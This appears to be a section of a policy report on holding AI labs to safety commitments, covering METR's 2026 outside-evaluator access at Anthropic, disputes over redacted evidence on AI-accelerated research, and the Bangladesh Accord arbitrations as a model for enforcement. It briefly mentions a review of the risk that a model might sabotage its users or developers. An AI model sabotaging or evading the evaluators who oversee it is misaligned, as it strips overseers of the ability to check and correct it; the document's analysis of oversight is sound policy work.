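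METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful editor would have dropped a weak and marginal claim anyway. The high bar for contesting redactions is more worrying, because a redaction that METR decides not to contest never becomes a dispute, so an arbitration clause would not address it. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. That seems right for 2026, when participation was voluntary and each company could leave without explanation.

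METR's internal rules add to this caution. METR tells its staff not to comment on labs from non-public information, and trains new employees with mock questioning. It warns them not to confirm even that METR lacks access to something, because that reveals information by exclusion. The rule is sensible for casual conversation, but a lab's refusal of access is what a right to disclose limits is supposed to let an evaluator report. METR therefore has to make any such disclosure through official publications, after negotiation.

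### Anthropic's October announcement

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive this access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six also received company equipment and a workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that the six could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

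Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Press reports differed in which of these points they emphasised. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators, whereas EconoTimes led with the fact that Anthropic had kept the authority to require redactions. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) described publication as free except for sensitive information.

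How narrow this is depends on what counts as sensitive. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The first category is fairly small, but the second could cover most of what an evaluator would need to cite in a report on how fast a lab's models are improving. However, Anthropic gives these categories to explain why it uses evaluators, and the contract may define redactions more tightly.

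Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Redaction makes tests hard to repeat, because another team can't redo an analysis of numbers it isn't allowed to see.

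### The assessment of 5 November

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks after the announcement. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. This matters for safety because a lab whose models help build their successors could produce new models faster than anyone outside can assess them.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which labs sell model use), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

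METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not have surprised METR. Most but not all of the team shared this view, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Part of the evidence is public. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 its models' scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.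 METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its highest-level conclusions about risk, though METR could share the conclusions themselves freely. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material was confidential and could help competitors speed up their own work. METR says at the start of the assessment that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" in it. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

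METR lists in a table important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It says that this table, together with notes elsewhere in the text, covers every redaction important to its conclusions. This is better than the spring pilot, where METR left many smaller redactions unmarked. But METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic asked it to remove.

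### Whether the October terms governed the November report

The assessment seems to have run under different terms from Anthropic's October commitment to "narrow redactions", so what looks like a breach within three weeks probably wasn't one.

METR had been working for nine weeks when Anthropic made its announcement, and it finished two weeks later. It also had less access than an employee on the risk team would have had. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR worked from records and interviews without requesting or receiving access to the unreleased models. Most importantly, a right to redact "any non-public information" is about as broad as a redaction right can be. If the same contract covered both, Anthropic's October description of its redaction right was misleading.

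The two arrangements overlapped somewhat. METR refers to a statement of its general approach for its right to disclose redactions, dated 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, and the same people may have worked under both. Neither organisation has published the contracts, so it is an inference, though a fairly strong one, that an older and broader agreement covered the assessment. The November report therefore can't show how Anthropic will use the October terms. The first report by the six-person team will be a better test, if METR states which redaction right applied to it.

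### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports on the dangers its models might pose. In the public August 2026 edition, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version as part of its assessment. According to Brinsa, that version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. But it also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

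METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times for one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as about two rather than less than two.

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Those omissions matter if Anthropic cares about the factor of two as a boundary, as its wording suggests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic set for itself.

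Outside access clearly helped here, because without METR the public would have had only the August sentence. Anthropic had the same right to redact any non-public information from this review, so it could presumably have removed the private wording. A company that used redaction mainly to avoid embarrassment would have started with that passage. Anthropic's decision to leave it in makes its stated reason for the other redactions more believable, though this is only one example and the public can't see what else was redacted.

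On the other hand, readers learned about the private wording because Anthropic chose to allow its disclosure, which METR could not have insisted on under those terms. They also learned about it more than two months after the public report, a long delay given that METR thinks Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled.

### What the notice of redactions achieved

METR got its notice onto the first lines of the assessment without going near a tribunal, and people noticed it. Bot Mutiny's headline the next day mentioned the redactions, and Brinsa put them in his title. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended them in public. He conceded that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's findings, but said that the missing details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. By 9 November Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential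 RSI in 2027* (2026), was suggesting that Congress ask for the full report and subpoena Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

An arbitration would barely have reached the point of appointing an arbitrator in that time. If the right to disclose limits is meant to stop readers from mistaking a partial report for a complete one, it worked quickly.

It did much less to help them judge whether METR was right. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what to make of it. Even if METR was honest and careful, another competent team could have weighed that evidence differently, and outside teams can't see it to check. METR said that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

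The loss varies by conclusion, and for the headline estimate it looks moderate. Anthropic allowed METR to publish benchmark results that included unreleased models. These results matter a good deal because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is also about as wide as the range of benchmark estimates that readers can see. The two ranges measure different things, but their similar width suggests that the hidden evidence did not settle the estimate.

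The loss looks much worse for the question of whether the acceleration will continue. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from speeding up further. He regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. A policymaker would probably want that analysis more than the estimate of current speed. A competitor would also want to read that analysis most of all, since it would indicate where to spend money next.

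McCandlish's defence deserves to be taken seriously, because if AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing a guide to making it faster would work against safety. But Anthropic's commercial interest would lead it to delete the same paragraphs as its stated safety reason would. According to Brinsa, METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. Outsiders cannot tell whether every cut fits that reason. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but if the report could not have been released without them, "then so be it".

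A notice of redactions keeps readers from being misled about how complete a report is. It can't replace the missing evidence, and disclosing the redactions doesn't oblige a lab to restore any of it. Letting a second qualified reader see the full text would do more for confidence in METR's conclusions. That reader could be Congress, as Mowshowitz suggests, or another evaluator, if Anthropic agreed.

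### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

All of this assumes that METR is worth trusting. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answers no. The essay responds to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors and dates from 16 September, before the October announcement and the November assessment.

Gyges argues first that METR is too close to the labs. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts tokens, which have a cash value. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.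 Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

Another objection is that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges ranks the remaining objection last, but it matters most for arbitration. Bank supervisors have the law behind them and a bank can't opt out, whereas Anthropic can remove METR if METR doesn't "play nice". Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable oversight powers, beyond the right to publish.

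METR's published policies address part of this. METR does not accept funding from AI companies, or donations made by or at the direction of frontier lab employees, though it still makes significant use of free tokens. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Its donors include several large foundations with no obvious stake in Anthropic, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should help with staffing. The policies address financial conflicts far better than friendships, which may lead people to go easy on their friends without noticing.

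In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR had access to five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

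Anthropic responded to this criticism by giving METR much deeper access in August. This is evidence against the idea that METR must flatter the company to be let back in. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to deploy, since METR did not ask Anthropic to give up much in any of these reviews. METR's view also moved against its own expectations in November. Its team had not expected substantial acceleration, which surprised Mowshowitz.

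Gyges is right that Anthropic can probably end the arrangement, and comparing it to bank supervision makes it look stronger than it is. METR is well informed and can usefully tell the public what it thinks, but it can't compel Anthropic to do anything about a model, so "observer" seems a fairer description than "check".

### Which of these disagreements an arbitrator could decide

Most of these disagreements are not breaches of contract. Anthropic presumably broke no promise to METR when it wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" in its public report. A lab could promise its evaluator that the public version of a risk report will fairly reflect the private one, and an arbitrator could then settle a dispute fairly easily by comparing the two documents. Without such a term, any complaint about the wording would have to come from a regulator or an investor who thought it misleading, and the estimate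 just below two would be a good defence.

Anthropic wrote the early warning threshold into its own policy, and METR has an opinion about whether the July models had crossed it, so their disagreement isn't a contract dispute either. They could send the question to expert determination only if both agreed, and the expert would face the same ambiguous evidence that left METR uncertain.

METR would almost certainly have lost if it had taken the redactions to arbitration under the terms of the November assessment. Anthropic would only have had to show that the information was non-public. METR's best argument would have been that the duty of good faith forbids redacting for a bad reason, but Anthropic's published reason is respectable, and METR has not accused it of having another.

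The October terms could produce a different result if "narrow" appears in the contract in some usable form. Suppose that the contract allowed Anthropic to remove only information that would help other developers go faster or help someone misuse a model. An arbitrator could then go through the disputed passages one at a time. Some might fail the test, such as a statement that the company's researchers disagreed about how much AI was helping them. Others, such as a comparison of the returns to different kinds of training, would plainly pass. The arbitrator would need enough technical knowledge to tell the difference and would have to read some of Anthropic's most valuable secrets to do it. (What an arbitrator could order after finding a redaction improper is a separate problem.)

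METR would have its clearest case if Anthropic deleted the redaction notice itself. METR had an express right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so an arbitrator could quickly identify the deletion as a breach. A dispute over how much detail the notice may contain would be more likely and harder to resolve, because both sides would be relying on rights in the agreement. METR might write that Anthropic had removed evidence about a particular bottleneck, and Anthropic might reply that naming the bottleneck reveals the secret. The contract could make such disputes easier to resolve by specifying what a notice must include, such as the subject of the missing evidence and the conclusion it supports.

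Disputes over access also depend on how the agreement is drafted. In the autumn Anthropic could decline individual requests, so a refusal was not a breach. If the October agreement promises roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk team has, an arbitrator could compare what each team could open. That standard would be easier to apply than OpenAI's promise to Apollo of "selected" models and "relevant" data. Whether Anthropic could remove METR altogether would depend on how long the agreement lasts and how either side may end it. If a term barred Anthropic from ending access because of an unfavourable finding, METR could enforce it, but would have to prove that the finding was Anthropic's reason.

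None of this helps if METR won't bring a claim. An evaluator that sets a high bar for contesting redactions in conversation will set a much higher one for contesting them before a tribunal, because it needs the company's cooperation for the next assessment. Transluce would face the same choice at OpenAI before taking a complaint to the board committee. Automatic outside review could avoid this problem. If an evaluator marked a redaction as important to its conclusions, a neutral reader would review the passage without anyone having to accuse the lab of anything. METR already compiles most of the list such a reader would need.

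## The Bangladesh Accord: factory-safety promises enforced by arbitration

An evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill is unlikely to take the lab to arbitration. In 2016, two union federations brought claims against two clothing brands that had signed the Bangladesh Accord, a contract on factory safety. The federations had much less to fear from the brands than such an evaluator has from a lab. These cases are the closest precedent for arbitrating an AI lab's safety commitments, because they also involved companies' promises about safety, outside inspectors and commercial information that the companies wanted to keep secret.

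### Rana Plaza and the contract that followed

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a garment-factory building in Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Three weeks later, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding five-year agreement. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the first signatories were 40 brands, eight Bangladeshi unions and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. By July 2015, the number of brands had risen to 220.

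*The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) gives the fullest account of the later disputes. Judith Levine was the tribunal's secretary, so the account is well informed but comes from an insider.

The brands bought their clothes from suppliers, so the Accord worked through the brands' power as customers. Each brand had to list its suppliers in Bangladesh and require them to accept inspections. Under Article 12, it also had to require them to meet fixed deadlines for the repairs the inspector ordered. Article 22 required the brand to agree on commercial terms that made those repairs affordable. These duties were heaviest for the factories that made most of a brand's clothes. Occasional suppliers had to accept only a limited inspection for high risks.

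A steering committee ran the programme, with three members from the brands, three from the unions and a chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. The committee, rather than any one brand, chose the chief safety inspector. It published a list of all the supplier factories, each factory's inspection report, and the names of factories that were slow to make repairs, but it kept secret which brand bought from which factory.

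### A binding clause with pieces missing

Under Article 5 of the Accord, the steering committee would first decide a dispute by majority vote within 21 days. Either party could then appeal the decision to "a final and binding arbitration process". Courts in the losing side's home country could enforce the award under the New York Convention, the treaty by which states recognise foreign arbitration awards.

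On the day the federations signed, Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) pointed out that the clause named no governing law, no arbitration rules and no seat. The seat is an arbitration's legal home and determines which courts supervise it, so if a brand refused to take part, the unions would have had no obvious court to ask for an order compelling it. Article 5 did refer to a model law from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, but that text is a template for national legislation and doesn't say who appoints an arbitrator when the parties can't agree.

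The parties filled most of these gaps after the disputes had begun. The brands argued that the gaps might make Article 5 unworkable, but agreed to use UNCITRAL's 2010 arbitration rules for these disputes only. Both sides accepted The Hague as the seat and asked the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation based there, to administer the cases. They never agreed on the governing law. The unions argued for Dutch law and the brands for Bangladeshi law.

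The unions were somewhat lucky, because a brand that wanted to obstruct the arbitration could have spent months arguing about whether a valid clause existed. An evaluator that signed a clause with so little detail would be relying on the lab to cooperate during a dispute between them.

### Two charges and a tied committee

The unions accused two brands of failing to make their suppliers complete repairs on time and failing to make the repairs affordable. They first took both cases to the steering committee, as Article 5 required. The committee appointed investigators, who met the brands and studied their documents. In the second case, the investigators agreed that the brand had had no systematic way of managing repairs until early 2016. But the committee split on whether that brand had broken the Accord, with all three union representatives voting yes and all three brand representatives voting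 no. The committee also failed to agree on the merits of the other case, and told the unions they could go to arbitration.

In their notices of arbitration, the unions asked for a declaration that the brands had broken the Accord, payment of repair money into an escrow account, and hazard pay for the workers. Both brands denied any breach and argued that the claims were inadmissible because the steering committee had never decided them. They said a proper decision would be a document showing "a deliberate and methodical assessment of the merits", and that without one there was nothing to appeal.

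The tribunal rejected this objection in September 2017. Its reasons, given in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), rest mainly on the text of Article 5, which did not specify what a decision must contain. A 21-day limit also hardly suggests a long written judgment. The committee had investigated, deliberated and recorded an outcome, and the tribunal refused to add requirements that the signatories had not adopted.

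If the ruling had been that a tie did not count as a decision, the three brand representatives could have blocked any arbitration against a brand by voting together. Evaluation agreements could have the same weakness. If an agreement allowed arbitration only after a lab's board committee had decided a dispute, a committee that never decided could prevent arbitration indefinitely, unless the clause let the evaluator proceed after a set number of days.

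The dates below come from the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) in the first case, the order on admissibility, and the Court's closing press release, *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018).

| Step | First brand | Second brand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unions file for arbitration | 8 July 2016 | 11 October 2016 |
| Brand responds | 6 October 2016 | 10 November 2016 |
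| Tribunal complete | 3 February 2017 | 3 February 2017 |
| Tribunal admits the claims | 4 September 2017 | 4 September 2017 |
| Parties report a settlement | 15 December 2017 | 18 January 2018 |
| Parties confirm that the brand has met its terms | 26 June 2018 | 26 June 2018 |
| Tribunal closes the case | 17 July 2018 | 17 July 2018 |

### The fight over secrecy

The 2010 UNCITRAL rules keep hearings private unless the parties agree otherwise, and allow publication of an award only with the parties' consent. They do not settle whether outsiders may know that a case exists, or whether the parties may publish their arguments. The two sides disagreed sharply about these questions.

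The unions wanted the Permanent Court of Arbitration to publish the brands' names, the written arguments, the transcripts and every award, leaving out only confidential business information. As a compromise, they offered to limit access to people already involved in the Accord. The brands wanted everything kept confidential, including the existence of the arbitrations. They said this was standard in commercial arbitration and that disclosing even the existence of the cases could irreparably damage their reputations. They were willing to publish a redacted award at the end, so that others could see how the tribunal had interpreted the Accord.

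The tribunal allowed the publication of basic facts about the cases but kept the brands anonymous. It found a "genuine public interest in the Accord", which had more than 200 signatories and covered over 1,600 factories and more than two million workers, and declined to impose blanket secrecy. But it also gave weight to the signatories' agreement that the public could read about factories but not link them to brands. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Decision on Admissibility of Claims and Confidentiality* (2017) mentions the brands' "reputational interests" as well as their business information.

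The tribunal decided how secret the arbitration should be partly by looking at how secret the underlying contract was. A tribunal that applied the same reasoning to an AI evaluation agreement would find many confidentiality terms, some of which keep the agreement's own terms secret. It might well conclude that the parties expected any arbitration to be secret too.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 4* (2017) closed the hearings and required the parties to keep their written arguments, evidence and correspondence confidential. The court would publish the tribunal's orders and awards on its website after redaction. A party could still disclose material when the law or a regulator compelled it, but normally had to give the other side seven days' notice. The tribunal could allow further disclosure if someone showed a need that outweighed the interest in confidentiality.

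The order also set up a procedure for disputed redactions that a lab and an evaluator could copy almost unchanged. Each side had 21 days after a ruling to propose redactions. The other side then had 14 days to object, and the proposing side had 14 more to reply. The disputed text stayed unpublished until the tribunal decided. The tribunal would remain in place after its final award to settle these disputes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms contain no comparable procedure.

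However, seven weeks could pass before the tribunal began to consider a contested passage, which is longer than Transluce's whole pilot at OpenAI. Disputed passages stayed hidden in the meantime, which favored the brands. When the parties disagreed about the published version of the September ruling, the tribunal accepted all the brands' additional cuts.

### What the brands paid

Neither case reached a hearing on the merits. The first brand settled in December 2017. IndustriALL said the settlement would make "substantial funds" available for repairs but gave no figure. The law firm Freshfields noted in its *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings* that the exact terms were confidential.

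The second brand's settlement was reported at $2.3 million. DW's *Unions hail deal to pay out for garment worker safety* (2018) described the whole sum as money for making factories safer, but IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) divided it into $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a fund that supports the two federations' work on pay and conditions in supply chains. The tribunal's published orders give no amounts, so these figures come only from the unions. The brand has not contradicted them, but it could hardly do so without identifying itself.

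The combined total is less clear. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018), published when the cases closed, states that the two brands paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs. If this announcement and the January one are both exact, the first brand paid at least $300,000. It may have paid far more, or the later announcement may just repeat the January figure loosely.

IndustriALL called the second settlement one of the largest payments a brand had ever made for dangers in its supply chain. But $2 million for 150 factories is about $13,000 each, which probably wouldn't cover much in a building that needs sprinklers, fire doors and structural work. The settlement may have mattered more because it showed that a brand could be made to pay.

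### Speed and leverage

The first case took 17 months from filing to settlement, and the second took 15. In the first case, it took almost seven months to form a full tribunal and another seven to get a ruling that the claims could proceed. By comparison, METR completed and published both its four-company pilot and its assessment of Anthropic within about nine months of 2026. If a lab lost an arbitration that moved at the pace of the Accord cases, it might already have retired the model by the time it had to restore a paragraph about it.

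The unions needed free legal help to last that long. Covington (2018), the American firm that represented them, worked without charge alongside Dutch lawyers. The arbitrators charged discounted hourly rates, but the unions still had to pay an initial deposit of €150,000 for the two cases, and the termination order in the first case left them with half the costs of the tribunal and the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

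Even without a hearing, the arbitrations seem to have put real pressure on the brands, and the timing would fit well with a wish to avoid handing over documents. In November 2017 the tribunal ordered the parties to hand over certain categories of documents by the 21st, and it issued a further order about documents on the 22nd. On the 23rd the unions and the first brand asked to suspend their case, "including all deadlines related to document production". The second brand settled eight days after the unions filed their reply, and a week after another order about documents. The approaching March hearing and the legal bills are plausible explanations too.

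A lab would probably feel the same pressure more strongly, since its internal records are worth more than a clothing company's. This would help an evaluator that wanted a settlement, but it would help the public much less, because a lab that settles to avoid producing documents will usually want the settlement to be confidential too.

The effect on the factories is harder to judge. When the unions filed the second case, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished its repairs, and all had at least one serious hazard outstanding. A year later, according to IndustriALL, one factory had gone from completing roughly 50% of its repairs to more than 90%, and the union credited the arbitration for progress at several. But many others were still near 50%. Repairs were also advancing across the whole programme, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

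### What the public learned

The published documents show that the cases existed, who brought and decided them, what the unions alleged in outline, and why the tribunal admitted the claims. They do not identify the brands or their factories, or include any of the evidence. They also do not show whether either brand broke the Accord, because the tribunal never decided that. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's termination order kept the confidentiality rules in force after the first case closed.

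The lack of a decision on the merits may be the largest loss. About 200 other brands had made the same promises under Articles 12 and 22. An award would have shown them how hard they had to push a slow supplier and how much of the cost they had to bear. Even an award that concealed the brands' names would have been useful, as the brands themselves had accepted. A settlement provides money sooner, but the next claimant has to argue the same points again.

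Published inspections almost certainly mattered more to workers than open hearings would have, because workers could learn about their own buildings without waiting for anyone to sue. By January 2018 inspectors had visited more than 1,800 factories and identified over 118,500 hazards, and IndustriALL reported that factories had fixed 83% of the dangers found in the first round. A public hearing would mainly have told shoppers and investors which brand was delaying. It wouldn't have told workers whether their factory's fire doors had arrived. Still, the secrecy removed a source of pressure that consumer campaigns rely on.

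However, the second brand's suppliers still had serious unrepaired hazards more than three years after Rana Plaza, even though the Accord was publishing inspection reports throughout. Publication alone was not enough, and a binding claim gave the unions a way to make the brand act.

An AI lab could make a similar trade by letting evaluators publish their main findings on a fixed schedule and keeping any later arbitration private. The public would then lose less from the arbitration's secrecy. This would be harder to arrange than it was in Bangladesh, because a factory's missing sprinklers are not a trade secret, whereas Anthropic argues that the evidence it cut from METR's November assessment could help competitors. The Accord could also publish hazards under the factory's name and withhold the brand's, but a report on a model's dangers nearly always identifies the lab that made it.

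It would also be difficult to keep a lab anonymous in arbitration. The Accord tribunal's confidentiality order covered any detail that could identify the brands. Because the Accord had more than 200 signatories, the tribunal could publish quite a lot without identifying them. There are only a few frontier developers, so almost any detail about the model, the date or the evaluator would identify the lab. A tribunal that promised a lab anonymity might have to withhold nearly everything.

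### How each side saw the result

The unions considered the cases a clear success. After the ruling on admissibility, IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord’s binding arbitration process scores legal win* (2017) quoted assistant general secretary Jenny Holdcroft as saying that brands "cannot shirk their responsibilities to worker safety". The federation's general secretary, Valter Sanches, called the settlement of the second case proof that binding agreements can hold multinational companies to account.

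The two brands denied the allegations, but little else is known of their view. Levine and Ambast note that the confidentiality rules prevented the brands' representatives from making public statements. Anonymity protected the brands from bad publicity, but it also left the unions' account largely unanswered.

The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* quotes a more cautious view from three lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills, who told companies considering the next Accord to note the "potentially far-reaching impact" of its commitments. More than 180 brands still signed the 2018 Accord in its first months. They evidently found the risk of arbitration tolerable, perhaps because the two test cases had ended fairly cheaply and without anyone being named.

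### What later agreements changed

The 2018 Accord repaired the arbitration clause by specifying The Hague as the seat, the Permanent Court of Arbitration as administrator, the latest UNCITRAL rules as the procedure and Dutch law as the governing law. This settled in advance several questions that the parties had argued over in 2016 and 2017.

Labour groups thought the process itself needed more work. Global Labor Justice's *Model Arbitration Clauses for Disputes Arising Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* credits the Accord with historic progress but calls its dispute mechanism "overly expensive, time consuming and less-than-transparent in practice". (It also states that deaths from factory fires and collapses fell by more than 95%. That figure depends heavily on whether the starting point includes Rana Plaza.)

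In June 2020, Global Labor Justice and three other groups published model arbitration clauses for unions and brands to copy into new contracts. According to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Model Arbitration Clauses for the Resolution of Disputes Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* (2020), the labour-law scholars Lance Compa and Katerina Yiannibas led the drafting, and the aim was a quicker, cheaper and more open procedure with final and binding results. The clauses cover remedies, costs and the choice of arbitrators. *A New Model Resolution System Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* (Eudeline, 2020) also lists transparency and exceptions to it among their subjects. With the exceptions written into the contract, the parties don't have to fight about secrecy after a dispute has started, as the unions and brands did for months.

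A fuller set of rules followed in July 2021. The International Accord's *International Labour Arbitration and Conciliation Rules* (2021) adapt the 2019 Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration to labour agreements. They cite the two Accord cases as evidence that procedures designed for commercial claims are badly suited to disputes about workers' safety, and acknowledge that unions and nonprofits cannot spend as much as companies or wait as long.

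The 2021 rules deal with delay mainly through a smaller tribunal and shorter deadlines. Unless the parties agree otherwise within seven days, one arbitrator hears the case instead of three. The parties have 14 days to agree on the arbitrator. If they fail, the Permanent Court of Arbitration normally sends them a list of at least three names, and they have another seven days to choose or rank them. An arbitrator could therefore be in place within about a month, compared with almost seven months in the first Accord case. An evaluation agreement could adopt these deadlines with few changes, although the list would need people who understand model testing.

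The International Accord replaced the Bangladesh agreement in September 2021 and has since expanded, and its current documents include a Pakistan agreement dated January 2026. In Bangladesh, a council of brands, unions and factory owners took over the inspections. The International Accord (2023) gives each country programme a chief safety officer who may not work for any company, union or factory. The steering committee may not interfere with that officer's technical work, including "the publishing of reports". No terms that OpenAI or Anthropic has made public give an evaluator this much freedom.

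Arbitration itself may have become weaker. IndustriALL's *International Accord for Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry* describes an independent arbitration mechanism that "can only be used if a company agrees" to it. Read literally, that would let a brand accused of a breach refuse to arbitrate, leaving the unions to sue in the brand's home courts. But The Fashion Law describes a streamlined procedure as optional, so the company's consent may be needed only for that procedure. To avoid this ambiguity, an evaluation agreement should state that the lab consents to arbitration by signing, so that it cannot refuse once a dispute arises.

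Other agreements have kept arbitration compulsory. LSE's *Enforceable brand agreements the solution to the problem* (2024) describes the Dindigul Agreement, in which H&M, Gap and PVH (the owner of Calvin Klein) made commitments to a local Indian union about gender-based violence at a supplier. The agreement is enforced through binding arbitration. It is hard for outsiders to find out how often anyone has used such clauses since 2018. Levine and Ambast call the Accord cases the first publicly known cases of their kind. Without a tribunal order like the one in those cases, a later case could begin and settle without the public learning of it.

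### Unions and evaluators as claimants

The unions had advantages that an AI evaluator usually lacks, though money is the least clear of these. The federations had support from their member unions but still relied on free lawyers. METR could probably afford an arbitration after its recent fundraising, but a small evaluator could not, and one that depends on fees from labs would be suing a source of its income.

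The unions also represented the people in danger. If a brand ignored a repair deadline, union members kept working in an unsafe building and could reasonably expect their union to act. An evaluator suffers little when a lab cuts a paragraph from the evaluator's report. Members of the public may be worse off, but they don't know about the paragraph and have no vote in the evaluator's decisions. The evaluator's staff may care deeply about publishing it, but nobody outside the organization can hold them to that.

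The brands also did not choose the unions. A brand that disliked IndustriALL could not replace it with a friendlier federation and stay in the Accord, whereas a lab selects its evaluators and can usually select others next time. The unions also dealt with many other brands, so a quarrel with two brands did not threaten the whole programme. An evaluator has only a few frontier developers to work with.

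Perhaps the most useful difference is that the Accord separated inspection from enforcement. Safety inspectors visited factories and published reports, while unions brought the claims, so inspectors did not have to accuse a brand of breach while also seeking its cooperation. METR and Apollo have to do both jobs, which helps explain why METR sets such a high bar for contesting redactions. The separation also gave the unions evidence that did not come from the brands. An evaluator in a dispute about access would mostly lack such independent evidence.

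The Accord suggests that this arrangement can work even when companies fund it. Global Deal's *Achieving effective human rights due diligence in the garment and textile industry* (2024) reports that the signatory companies pay for the International Accord's activities. The brands share control of appointments and budgets equally with the unions, under a neutral chair, and this protects the inspectors. In an AI version, several labs could pay into a common fund, a joint committee could appoint the evaluators, and a separate organisation could hold the right to arbitrate. An association of evaluators might hold that right, so that no single member would have to risk its access by complaining. The association would still depend on labs' goodwill to some degree, so a consumer group or a union of lab employees might be a tougher claimant.

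The White House Accord of September 2026 has no signatory in the unions' position. Labs would have to agree to add one, and they have no obvious reason to. The clothing brands accepted a binding contract three weeks after more than 1,100 garment workers died, when refusing would have been very hard to defend. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was alarming, but the labs have so far responded publicly only with pledges and pilot projects.

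## How secret an arbitration really is

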